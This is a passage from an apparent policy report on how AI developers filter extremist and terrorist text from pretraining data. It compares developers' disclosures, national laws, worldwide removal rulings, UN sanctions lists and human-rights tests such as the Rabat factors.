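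The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but they can also affect users elsewhere. DeepSeek (2026) offers the weights of its V4 models under the MIT License, which lets anyone download, modify and use them. The models' technical documentation doesn't mention GB/T 45654, so it is unclear how closely the company followed the standard. If it filtered its pretraining data to meet Chinese requirements, people who run the models in Brazil or Kenya are using models shaped by that filtering.

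### The EU's duty to describe

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. In section 3.2 of the summary template, providers describe in general terms any measures they took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The European Commission calls such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal material, and it mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. It is concerned that a model could reproduce illegal content and spread it on a large scale.

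A provider that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But neither the article nor the template requires it to filter anything. A provider that truthfully reported taking no measures against terrorist content might satisfy the duty to publish a summary, though no court has ruled on the point. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rule, doesn't check whether a provider used a particular document. The Commission leaves the lawfulness of collecting and processing data to other EU law.

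Because section 3.2 refers to Union law, a provider could complete it without consulting Germany's bans on the symbols of particular groups, which are national law. The definition in the 2021 regulation on terrorist content is the obvious one to use, but it doesn't fit training neatly because the regulation's exemptions for purposes such as journalism and research don't address a company that copies a terrorist group's communiqué to train a commercial model.

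### What developers have written

None of the eight developers in the table below mentions terrorist content or defines extremism. Three entries come from summaries for the EU not cited earlier in this report: Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). DeepSeek's entry comes from its technical documentation.

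| Developer and model | What it describes removing | Methods it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Content illegal under Union law | Possibly automated filters, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | Toxic documents | A toxicity classifier, plus quality classifiers |
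| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Possibly pornographic or violent content, and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material | Safety filtering |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Illegal content | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Content that "may be illegal" | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |
| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B | Illegal and harmful content | Source datasets with their own blacklists and classifiers, then the company's filters and safety classifiers |
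| DeepSeek, V4 | Personal and other sensitive information | Unspecified technical measures |

Much of the wording is noncommittal. OpenAI lists techniques that its measures "may include", and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised similar language from Microsoft because readers can't tell whether the company took the action. xAI excludes content that "may be illegal" but doesn't specify under whose law.

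The Swiss institute is more open. It trained its toxicity classifier on a public dataset and publishes the code it uses to prepare its data. An outsider could therefore run the classifier on the four Harbour Front documents and see which it would remove, even though the institute has no stated definition of extremism.

OpenAI named the American government list it uses against piracy sites, so it evidently doesn't regard the names of government lists as trade secrets. It hasn't mentioned any terrorist lists, which may mean that it doesn't use one.

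Chinese developers that sell in Europe face both sets of rules. They may have to screen for separatism to launch at home, while in Europe they must publish a summary that includes how they screen for a much narrower class of illegal content. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found an EU summary from only one of them, MiniMax. The lab's tracker now also includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, and the lab gives DeepSeek's a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

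### Could American law reach a training set?

Criminal laws on terrorist material predate large language models. No prosecutor in the United States, Britain, Germany or India is known to have charged anyone under them over a training set. Any account of what these laws require of training data therefore rests on the wording of the statutes and on rulings about people who kept or shared documents outside AI training.

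American law poses the least risk. The material support offence punishes people who give something to a listed group, and ordinary web crawling, such as copying an al-Qaida magazine from a public website, gives the group nothing. A developer that paid a group for its archive would be providing support, since money counts as support whatever the payer receives in return. A developer that worked with a group to prepare its writings for training might be too, because *Holder* covers expert help given in coordination with the group.

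Victims can also sue companies that knowingly give substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected such a claim against social media companies whose algorithms had recommended Islamic State content. The companies had treated the group much like any other user, and the court found too little connection between their services and the attack. A developer that crawls a group's writing has a weaker connection, because the group isn't its customer. A court might rule differently on a model that helped someone plan an attack, but that claim would concern the model's outputs.

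American sanctions law generally exempts books, films and other informational materials. No general federal law makes it a crime to possess terrorist propaganda, and the First Amendment would make such a law hard to defend. Because the First Amendment restricts only the government, a private company may remove text that the state could not ban. A developer can therefore keep an al-Qaida magazine in its training data and delete the manifesto of a lawful political party.

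### Britain's possession offence

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, possess or view online information that is likely to be useful to someone preparing or committing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. But in *R v K* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that the material must offer practical help, so a text that only encourages terrorism falls outside the offence.

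A filter based on section 58 would keep the Harbour Front's communiqué, even though it urges supporters to plant bombs, because it doesn't explain how to make them. The filter might remove an army manual on explosives, although no terrorist wrote it. A developer worried about section 58 would do better to copy O'Brien and colleagues' filter for weapons knowledge than to block the names of banned groups.

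The law is less clear about what the developer would have to know. In *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), the House of Lords held that defendants must know that they have the document and what kind of information it contains. A developer with billions of web pages can be fairly sure that some are bomb-making manuals without knowing which. No British court has decided whether this general awareness is enough. Since 2019 the statute has recognised an excuse for people who had no reason to believe that a document was likely to contain such information, but a developer that has read the research on web crawls may struggle to rely on it.

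Filtering can give a developer the knowledge that the offence requires. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 documents as terrorist manuals, and the developer keeps them in a separate folder to test its next classifier. The developer now knows what the documents are and would need a reasonable excuse for keeping them. The statute gives journalism and academic research as examples. A court would probably accept genuine safety work as well, but none has yet had to decide.

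Sharing a dataset carries more legal risk than keeping it private. Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers people who distribute a terrorist publication, or possess one in order to distribute it. Such publications include those that encourage terrorism as well as those that give practical help. The distributor must intend to encourage or assist terrorism, or be reckless about doing so. A developer that studied its data, found terrorist material and released the dataset anyway might find it harder to deny recklessness than one that never studied its data.

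Britain's speech offences on proscribed groups apply poorly to AI training, because a company that stores someone else's essay neither invites support for a group nor expresses an opinion. If the company's model later praises the group, a court would have to decide whether the company had expressed an opinion, which is also untested.

### German law and model weights

In Germany, whether it is legal to have extremist material depends largely on what a person intends to do with it. Section 86 of the Criminal Code prohibits distributing propaganda for banned organisations, and producing, stocking or importing it for distribution, but not keeping a private copy. Section 91 makes it an offence to obtain instructions for a serious attack on the state only if the person intends to carry one out. A developer that trained a model privately on Hamas leaflets would therefore appear to commit no offence.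 If it published the leaflets in an open dataset, it would need to rely on an exception such as the one for research.

The law is less certain when a developer releases the model itself. The code applies to content held in any form of data storage, so a prosecutor would have to show that the weights contain the propaganda. Two courts differed on that issue in copyright cases in November 2025. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled that an image model's weights did not store copies of its training pictures. A week later, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

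If criminal courts followed the Munich ruling, releasing a model that can recite a banned group's leaflet might count as distributing the leaflet. Nobody has tested this idea. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, which in German law can include recognising a risk and accepting it.

A developer can reduce the risk of recitation without deleting any training data. When training Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute used a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in fifty when it scores the model's predictions. The model isn't directly trained to predict those tokens, so it has difficulty repeating long passages word for word. The institute wanted to prevent the model from memorising text, especially copyrighted works, but the technique should also work for a manifesto, though the model could still learn the manifesto's arguments.

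### Forfeited books and blocked pages in India

A developer that copies a Khalistan campaign's website for training doesn't obviously advocate secession or support a banned group, so India's Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act may not apply. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of cases based on possession. In *Thwaha Fasal* (2021) it allowed bail for two students from Kerala whom police had caught with Maoist literature. In *Vernon Gonsalves* (2023) it held that possessing literature, even if it promotes violence, was not in itself a terrorist offence. Both rulings were on bail and left the question of guilt open, and Gonsalves had already spent almost five years in jail. An arrest could therefore be serious for a company with staff in India, even if the case eventually failed.

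State governments can also declare a publication forfeited if they believe it contains certain kinds of prohibited material, and police can then seize copies anywhere in India. In August 2025 the administration of Jammu and Kashmir declared 25 books forfeited, saying they promoted secessionism. They included works by the novelist Arundhati Roy and the constitutional scholar A. G. Noorani. No court has decided whether such an order covers a digital copy in a training set stored on a server in India.

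Website blocking could affect training data more directly. A section 69A order can stop a crawler from collecting a page, though it doesn't oblige a developer to delete a private copy. A crawler in Mumbai using an ordinary connection couldn't retrieve the blocked page, while one in Virginia still could. So a developer could unintentionally apply Indian law to its training data, and because the orders are confidential, it might never learn why the page was missing.

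## The case for following state law, whether every country's or one country's

A developer whose crawler can't reach pages blocked under Indian law is following that law by accident. A developer could also follow state law deliberately, in two simple ways. Under the union rule, it would remove any material banned in at least one country where it offers the model. Under a single-state rule, it would follow one country's list or law, most likely its own country's. None of the eight developers compared above says it follows either rule for extremist text.

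### Obeying every country

A company that sells a product in forty countries has to obey the law in all forty. If separate versions cost too much, it can build one that meets the strictest requirement on every point. Pretraining a leading model is far too expensive to repeat for each market, so a developer may be tempted to filter its training data the same way. If the filter worked, no government could complain that the model had learned from text banned in its country.

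Removing material everywhere also stops people from reaching it through another country. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) concerns a video of a teenager stabbing a bishop, Mar Mari Emmanuel, during a sermon in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked them for anyone with an Australian internet address. The Commissioner objected that many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country. Neither side seemed to dispute that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from everyone in Australia.

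In July 2024 a 17-year-old in north-west England searched X for the same video minutes before he left home to murder three girls at a dance class in Southport. The Southport Inquiry concluded in April 2026 that he had probably watched it, and called X's decision to keep hosting it "deeply regrettable". The footage was legal in Britain, so the government had no legal way to have it taken down. An Australian order with worldwide effect would have removed those posts from X.

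This is the best evidence that one country's ban can protect people in another, but it is limited. The killer had been obsessed with violence for years, and the video was available on other sites. The Inquiry said only that the footage might have strengthened his resolve. It also declined to recommend a power to force the removal of such material, because Parliament had already debated this and left adults free to see it.

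The killer also had an al-Qaeda training manual, which is legal to own in the United States but a crime to possess in Britain without a reasonable excuse. Under the union rule, a developer would remove the manual from the training data of a model used in both countries. No VPN or cleverly worded request could then make the model recite it from memory. But the model could still read a copy that a user pasted in or a web search found, and it might have learned parts of the manual from quotations that the filter missed.

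### Obeying one country

A single government's list is easier to apply, and easier to check because anyone can compare it with what a developer claims to remove. Governments can also draw on classified information and have more money for research than most other organisations that keep lists. Meserole and Byman estimate that a well-researched, constantly updated worldwide list would cost up to several million dollars a year, which is more than nearly all technology companies can afford.

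Companies without a list have to judge each case individually. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he "woke up one morning and decided" to take the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer offline. Meserole and Byman consider outside lists flawed but preferable to this kind of decision. By 2019, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had said that they used government lists to moderate their services.

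A democratic government's list is also open to challenge in ways that a company's private list is not. Legislators can question ministers about an entry, courts can overturn it, and voters can replace the government.

Supporters of this rule could add that the company's own government can punish it for disobeying. American companies must refuse service to groups on the State Department's list. But that duty doesn't cover copying a group's public writings, so the argument is much weaker for documents than for user accounts.

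### Three short lists

Suppose a company based in Arden sells one model in three invented countries. Brell is home to the Harbour Front, the violent independence movement from the earlier example. Corvia has banned two peaceful organisations: the River Assembly, which wants a referendum on independence for a river valley, and the Open Pulpit, a pacifist church.

| Group | Arden | Brell | Corvia | Union rule | Intersection rule | Arden's list alone |
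|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Brigade | Banned | Banned | Banned | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Dawn Column | Banned | Banned | – | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Lantern Army | Banned | – | Banned | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Salt Cartel | Banned | – | – | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Harbour Front | – | Banned | – | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| River Assembly | – | – | Banned | Remove | Keep | Keep |
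| Open Pulpit | – | – | Banned | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| **Total** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The three lists have eleven entries between them but name only seven groups. The union rule removes text from all seven, while the intersection rule, which removes only what every country bans, removes text from one.

Suppose Corvia now bans an eighth group, an association of journalists. If 5 million of the model's 100 million users live in Corvia, its decision also applies to the 95 million who live elsewhere, starting with the next model the company trains. The intersection rule still removes one group's text, and Arden's list still has four names.

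Taking a group off the list is harder under the union rule. If Brell lifts its ban on the Dawn Column, Arden's ban still keeps the group's writing out of the model. Under the intersection rule, any one country can restore a group's text by lifting its ban, so if Brell lifts its ban on the Ash Brigade, the company removes nothing. Adding a country never shortens the union list and never lengthens the intersection list.

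Actual lists of terrorist groups show a similar gap, even among close allies. Meserole and Byman compared the lists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have similar definitions of terrorism and share intelligence about terrorist groups. In 2019 nearly half of the groups were on only one of the five lists, and just 11 were on all of them. That number falls to five without the six groups that were counted as listed by New Zealand because the UN had listed them.

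### Stricter than the strictest country

One objection to the union rule is that it can be stricter than even the most restrictive country's law. Arden and Corvia each ban four groups, but the union bans seven. A union that included Russia, China and India would remove the writings of three groups, although none of those governments has asked for all three to be removed. They are the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Russia bans; the campaign for a Khalistan referendum, which India bans; and the World Uyghur Congress, an organisation of exiles that China has designated as terrorist, according to Meserole and Byman.

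One reply is that a company can limit which countries' bans it must count by choosing where to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered their chatbots in China or Russia, so neither would have to count those countries' bans. But under this rule, every expansion into a new country would also be a decision about which political text to filter. If the company in Arden had started with only Arden and Brell, launching in Corvia would have meant removing the River Assembly's arguments from the training data for its existing customers too. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't limit where the model is used, because people can download the weights almost anywhere.

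Another reply is that the losses would be small, since seven groups, or even seventy, might account for a tiny share of several trillion tokens. But that share is a poor measure of the harm, because a Sikh in Vancouver who asks about the case for Khalistan needs the campaign's own arguments, and the rest of the data is little help with those.

The union rule also goes further than most laws require. Laws against publishing, hosting or possessing extremist material may not cover a private training set. A company might be able to comply with a country's speech law by stopping the finished model from producing certain text there. The argument that companies must obey the law everywhere supports worldwide removal only if a country can demand it.

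### When courts order removal everywhere

No court is known to have ordered an AI developer to delete extremist text from a training set. The closest precedents concern search engines and social networks, and courts have disagreed about them.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to hide a seller's websites from search results worldwide. The seller had used a rival's trade secrets, and an earlier order limited to Canada had failed to stop the harm. The judges doubted that the order would offend other countries, and said Google could ask for a change if complying meant breaking a foreign law. Google then got a court in California to block enforcement in the United States. *Direito Digital e Soberania Jurisdicional no STJ* (Costa and Wachowicz, 2025) recounts that the Canadian courts kept their order anyway.

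The EU's highest court issued two relevant rulings within ten days in 2019. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority wanted Google to apply the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about them removed, on every version of its search engine. The court decided that EU law did not require this, Dawn reported. The ruling did not bar individual member states from requiring it.

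The other case, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, began when a user called an Austrian Green politician a "corrupt oaf". The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, provided the court took international law into account. The order could also cover identical comments and, in some circumstances, equivalent ones. Austria's Supreme Court then required Facebook to delete the insults everywhere (Robertson, 2020, *Facebook must delete insults to Austrian politician worldwide, says court*). In a statement carried by Netimperative, Facebook had warned that this would undermine the principle that one country may not impose its speech laws on another.

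Brazil's Superior Court of Justice went further in November 2024, ruling by majority that a worldwide removal order does not in principle violate other countries' sovereignty. The food company Liotécnica had sought the removal of a YouTube video that claimed to show rats in its products. Google would have to prove an actual conflict with a foreign law, not just a possible one. A dissenting judge argued that a service's worldwide reach doesn't give Brazilian courts worldwide authority.

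The Australian court reached the opposite result in the case of the stabbed bishop. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to make the posts inaccessible to people in Australia. Justice Kennett accepted that X could reasonably choose to delete them everywhere, as other platforms had done. But he did not think the law could require this, because an Australian official would then control what people with no connection to Australia could see, which he considered a matter for each country's own government. Experts on American law for both sides agreed that a US court would not enforce the order.

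Kennett ruled only on a temporary injunction, and the Commissioner later dropped the case, so the court never gave a final judgment on the point. Winston (2026) reports in *Musk's X fought to keep Bondi massacre content online* that X was fighting three more of the Commissioner's removal orders in July 2026.

The newest ruling involves material that hardly anyone defends. A woman in British Columbia obtained an order for X to delete an intimate image that someone had posted without her consent. X couldn't block a single province, so it blocked the image throughout Canada and left it visible elsewhere. In *Re X Corp* (2025), the Civil Resolution Tribunal imposed the maximum penalty of 100,000 Canadian dollars, reasoning that the woman still had to live with knowing that most of the world could see the picture. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the tribunal reversed itself on 2 November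 2026, ruling that it could not penalise X and that blocking the image in Canada was a reasonable response to the harm.

Costa and Wachowicz see a growing acceptance of worldwide orders, but they wrote before the reversal in British Columbia. The orders that courts have upheld also concern particular websites, comments or videos, usually in disputes between private parties. None resembles a standing instruction to remove everything written by the political groups on a list. These cases suggest that a company may apply the union rule voluntarily, but they provide little support for requiring it to.

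Kennett's objection is stronger when applied to training data. X could block a post in Australia and leave it up in Canada, but a developer that deletes a document before pretraining deletes it for every user. Any government that ordered the deletion would therefore be deciding for the whole world what a model could learn.

### A list that foreign users cannot vote on

Following one country's law avoids the ever-growing union of every country's definitions, but it also applies one government's decisions to users in other countries. A Brazilian user can't vote for the American president, question the secretary of state in Congress or easily challenge a designation in an American court. The State Department's list is also meant to serve American interests. When the department designated three groups based in Europe in August 2026, European voters had no say. If American developers had been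 following the list, the groups' writings would have been missing from the training data for the next models that Europeans used.

Even a developer that has settled on one country's law must choose between that country's terrorist list and its speech law. Filtering by the American list, for example, would remove Hamas's statements, while filtering by American speech law would keep nearly all of them.

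If every company followed its home government's law, Chinese developers would follow China's. DeepSeek's users in Kenya would then get a model that reflected Chinese rules on separatism, while Kenyans using an American model would get one that reflected the State Department's list. Anyone who accepts the second result but rejects the first needs a reason other than where the company is based. One plausible reason is how accountable each government is, but neither is accountable to users in Kenya.

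A defender of the home-country rule could reply that variety is useful. American, French and Chinese models would have different gaps, so a user who suspected a gap in one model could ask another, whereas the union rule would have every company selling in the same markets remove text from the same groups. This variety would help careful researchers. It would help most people less, because they are unlikely to consult several models or to know that anything is missing, particularly while developers disclose so little about their filters.

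### Counting only countries with independent courts

As a compromise, the company could count a country's bans only if independent courts can review them. It could combine this condition with the union rule or use it to decide which single country to follow. In the invented example, suppose Corvia's judges take instructions from its president. Corvia's bans would no longer count, so the union would fall from seven groups to five, and the peaceful church and the referendum campaign would return to the training data. The intersection would rise from one group to two, because Arden and Brell both ban the Dawn Column.

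This would deal with the clearest abuses. Meserole and Byman observe that authoritarian governments often use terrorist lists against dissidents and human rights activists, whereas democracies typically check that a listed group engages in or supports terrorism. A ban that a government must defend before a judge is likely to rest on better evidence than one that nobody can contest.

Courts, however, apply the laws they have. Indian judges can overrule their government, but the statute they apply treats peaceful support for secession as unlawful. Austrian judges ordered the worldwide removal of an insult that would probably have been protected political speech in the United States. Independent courts in one country can also disagree, as the English courts did over Palestine Action.

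Brazil is a harder case because a test of judicial independence might well admit it, and the union would then include bans that the American government considers censorship. It is a democracy whose supreme court has often ruled against those in power. Its judges, led by Justice Alexandre de Moraes, regularly issue worldwide orders to remove posts and accounts, according to the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, a strong critic of the orders. President Trump's media company and the video site Rumble have sued Moraes in Florida, arguing that he is trying to censor Americans. In February 2025 a federal judge refused them an emergency order, noting that Moraes had not served his orders through the proper international channels and that nobody had tried to enforce them in the United States, as The Rio Times' *Free Speech Battle* reported. The companies were still pursuing the case in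 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump Media battles Brazilian government in novel censorship case* (2026).

Someone would also have to decide which countries pass. If the company decided, it would be judging governments that can fine it or close their markets to it, and it would have a reason to be generous to large customers. If its home government decided, that government would have allies to protect. An academic index of judicial independence would be more neutral, but the company would still have to choose the index and the passing score, and a country near the line could pass one year and fail the next. Each change would alter the training data for every user, including those in countries whose laws had stayed the same.

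## The case for a standard no single government sets

A developer that recognized only bans from countries with independent courts would still be choosing between governments. It could avoid that choice by adopting a standard shared by many states or one written by scholars and industry groups. The main candidates are the UN Security Council's sanctions list, the free-speech tests in human-rights law, and definitions that describe violent conduct without naming any group.

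### The Security Council's list

The UN Security Council's sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State has more international authority than any national list. The Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so every member state must enforce the sanctions. A government could hardly object to a developer removing the writings of a group that the government itself must sanction.

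A committee of the Council's 15 members decides by consensus whom to list. It also considers requests for removal and reviews existing entries, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1267/1989/2253 Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant* (2024). A listing brings an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, none of which restricts what people may write or read. The list also included the Taliban until the Council split it in two in June 2011, according to the Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sanctions committees*.

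The experts who monitor the sanctions reported to the UN Security Council (2026) that the al-Qaida and Islamic State list had 252 individuals and 89 entities in mid-December 2025. They were concerned that the sanctions committee had added only one name all year. The committee added two more on 26 March 2026 and announced them in separate UN Security Council notices, both titled *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). It removed three entries in October, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the UN's announcement.

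The committee works by consensus, so any one member can block a name. China blocked the listing of Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, for years and gave way only in 2019, although the group had been on the list since 2001. Removals can also be inconsistent. In November 2025 the Council removed Syria's president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, but not Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group he had led to power.

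The list has gaps even within its own subject. The monitoring experts named three men who did media work for al-Qaida's Yemeni branch, which publishes the magazine *Inspire*, but none of them was on the list. A filter that searched for the branch's name would probably catch the magazine, but one that searched only for listed individuals would miss anything else these men wrote.

The bigger gap is everything unconnected with al-Qaida, Islamic State or the Taliban, and it has already affected technology companies. In 2016 several of them set up a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, so that each company could spot a video that another had removed. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), later took it over. The companies had no common definition of terrorism, so they agreed to include only material from groups under UN sanctions (GIFCT, 2021).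 By July 2021 the database covered 320,000 photos and videos. About 93 per cent came from those groups, and the rest from three attacks that the perpetrators had filmed.

Under the rule, the database excluded the manifestos of the men who carried out the far-right attacks in Norway in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019, because none of them belonged to a group on the UN list. The database couldn't handle PDF files anyway. The El Paso attacker had named the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. A developer that filtered its training data by the UN list alone would keep all three texts.

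Defenders of the Security Council's list can reply that it was never meant to be complete. Developers could treat it as a minimum that nearly everyone accepts, then add a few narrow categories. GIFCT took this approach in 2021, when it decided to add attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications, and links that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had reported to companies. This is a sensible fix, but someone has to decide which manifestos to include, so the standard no longer comes from the Security Council alone.

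Developers would also have to pick the right UN list. The consolidated list, which GIFCT's members used, combines all the UN's sanctions lists, including the one for North Korea's weapons programme. As Meserole and Byman point out, it includes many groups that have never engaged in terrorism. Filtering out every document that mentions a name on it could remove news stories about North Korean banks.

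### What to do with a borrowed list

Meserole and Byman wrote their 2019 guide for companies deciding which accounts to close. They proposed three tests for a list for global use: any group that meets the definition should be equally likely to appear, whatever its ideology; the list should cover the whole world; and its keepers should update it almost immediately.

They found no list that passed all three tests. Academic datasets were the fairest but came out late. One dataset of terrorist groups worldwide, published in 2019, covered events only up to 2016. Advocacy organisations such as the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremists, worked faster but mostly within one country. Their lists also reflected their own missions and included people who had never called for violence. Government lists were better resourced, but political interests affected which groups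 they included. In 2019 the lists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had only three far-right groups between them, two of which Canada had added that June.

Meserole and Byman advised companies to use government lists with caution and to begin with their own definition, which should exclude peaceful dissidents, state forces, ordinary criminals, and rebels who fight only soldiers. They used Facebook's definition as a model, but narrowed it from violence against "persons or property" to violence against noncombatants. They also wanted companies, governments, academics and civil society to build a shared database of possible terrorist groups. Each company could then produce its own list by choosing which criteria a group had to meet.

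The advice needs some adjustment for training data. Speed matters a great deal to a social network during an attack, but much less to a developer working with a crawl that is already months old. Coverage of older groups matters more, because the web has plenty of text by groups that broke up long ago, such as West Germany's Red Army Faction. A shared database would suit a developer only if it kept these defunct groups, which governments have little reason to keep on a list.

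A blocklist of group names removes newspaper articles about a listed group along with the group's own material, as in the Harbour Front example. A social network can close the group's account and still let newspapers write about the group on the site. Meserole and Byman argue that an imperfect list is better than a chief executive's whim, and their argument is therefore stronger for closing accounts than for filtering documents.

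### What human-rights law allows

Human-rights law sets conditions for restricting speech rather than naming banned groups. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 states have joined. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" across borders. A state may restrict that freedom only through a law, only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals, and only as far as necessary.

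Article 20 requires states to ban propaganda for war. It also requires them to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred, but only when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, warned in 2011 that states must clearly define offences such as "extremist activity" and "glorifying" terrorism so that these offences don't restrict speech needlessly.

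Article 20 leaves out some terrorist writing, because a call to bomb tax offices needn't express hatred of any nation, race or religion. For that, a developer could turn to the UN's special rapporteurs on counterterrorism, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. The first of them, Martin Scheinin, proposed a model definition in 2010. An act is terrorism only if it meets three conditions:

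- it involves taking hostages, or serious or deadly violence against members of the public, whether carried out or intended;
- its purpose is to terrify the public or to compel a government or international organisation to do something;
- it is already a serious crime under national law.

Damage to property alone doesn't count, so breaking into an arms factory and wrecking equipment wouldn't qualify. Campaigning for a referendum on Khalistan would fall far short of the definition. Scheinin also proposed an offence of incitement, for people who spread a message in order to incite terrorism and so create a danger that someone will commit it. In 2018 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who then held the post, wrote to Facebook that its definition of terrorism was too broad and urged it to adopt one in line with Scheinin's narrower definition.

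### Six questions about one speech

In 2012 experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which helps courts decide when hateful speech is serious enough to be a crime under Article 20. It lists six factors, and speech must meet the threshold on all of them.

Suppose a ferry fire kills nine dockers in the Harbour Front's home port. Rumours blame the Inlanders, a minority who moved to the coast for work. Two nights later Joren Vask, a union leader who once commanded a militia, tells a crowd in the main square: "They burned our brothers. You know their street. Tonight we burn them out."

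| Rabat factor | What a court could learn about the speech | What the words alone show |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Nine people have just died, and gangs have already attacked Inlanders | That the speaker blames someone for deaths |
| Speaker | The dockers trust Vask, and some served under him | Nothing |
| Intent | He had told friends that he wanted the street empty by morning | Probably a wish to cause violence, unless someone is quoting |
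| Content and form | He calls directly for arson | The same |
| Extent | He speaks to 3,000 people, and local radio carries it live | Nothing |
| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | The street is ten minutes' walk away | "Tonight", with no date |

Vask's speech meets all six factors. Forty years later, an actor speaks the same lines in a play about the fire, and the speech fails nearly every factor except content. The audience came for a play, the actor doesn't want anyone hurt, and nobody is going to march on the street.

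A filter might have only the last column to work with. The program that extracts training text from a web page usually keeps the main text and discards the layout, pictures and comments. Many developers keep the web address and the crawl date, but that date shows when a crawler copied the page, not when Vask spoke. If 400 websites carry the speech, removing duplicates may leave only one copy and no evidence of how far the speech spread. That copy could come from a sympathiser's blog or from the theatre.

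A developer can recover some of this context by also showing the web address to the language model that judges each document. The model would often recognise a newspaper or a university, and it may learn who Vask was if the page has an introduction. It still couldn't tell how likely the crowd was to act unless someone had written that down, and looking up the answer for billions of documents would be impractical.

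The likelihood factor also concerns the wrong audience. A court uses it to judge whether the crowd in the square would attack the Inlanders, but a developer wants to know whether a model trained on the speech might one day help or encourage somebody else to commit violence. The Rabat Plan has no test for that. Under the plan, merely circulating a text is also not enough for incitement, so a strict reading would never condemn a developer for copying the speech, and the filter would remove nothing.

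A developer can still use the Rabat test's factor on content and form, along with some clues about intent. The resulting filter targets direct calls to violence. It is close to the EU's definition of terrorist content and protects speech less than the full Rabat test does.

### Rules written for governments

Another objection is that the Covenant binds states. Article 19 requires restrictions on speech to be set by law, but a company can't pass laws, and protecting public order isn't its job. Writers also have no right to be included in a company's training data, just as novelists have no right to make a bookshop stock their books.

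Supporters reply that companies have human-rights responsibilities of their own. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid harming people's rights wherever they operate. In 2018 David Kaye, then the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to base their rules on human-rights law instead of their own preferences or each country's demands. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, did some of this in 2021 when it applied the Rabat factors to Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook.

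The bookshop comparison also leaves out readers. Article 19 protects people who seek and receive ideas as well as those who publish them. A Sikh in Vancouver who wants to understand the case for Khalistan has an interest in access to the campaign's writings, even if the campaign has no right to have the developer include them in the training data.

Applied to AI developers, Article 19 would require them to publish their filtering rule, state its purpose and remove no more than that purpose requires. None of the eight developers compared earlier has published a definition of extremism, so none could meet the first requirement. The last would also be demanding, because a developer would have to explain why a milder measure, such as blocking dangerous replies, wouldn't work.

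The Covenant is also less universal than its membership suggests. The United States joined in 1992 but refused to accept Article 20 where it conflicts with American free-speech rights. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified it. Most leading AI developers are based in these two countries. An American company may still follow Article 20 voluntarily, but it can't claim that its government has fully accepted the rule.

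### Definitions of conduct

Scholars have tried to define terrorism and extremism without relying on any government's list or law. In the 1980s the Dutch researcher Alex Schmid and a colleague reviewed more than 100 definitions of terrorism and found little overlap. Schmid then asked other academics to comment on drafts of a shared definition. The version he published in 2011 describes terrorism as violence meant to spread fear and coerce people for political ends, directed mainly at civilians and noncombatants, and intended to influence a wider audience.

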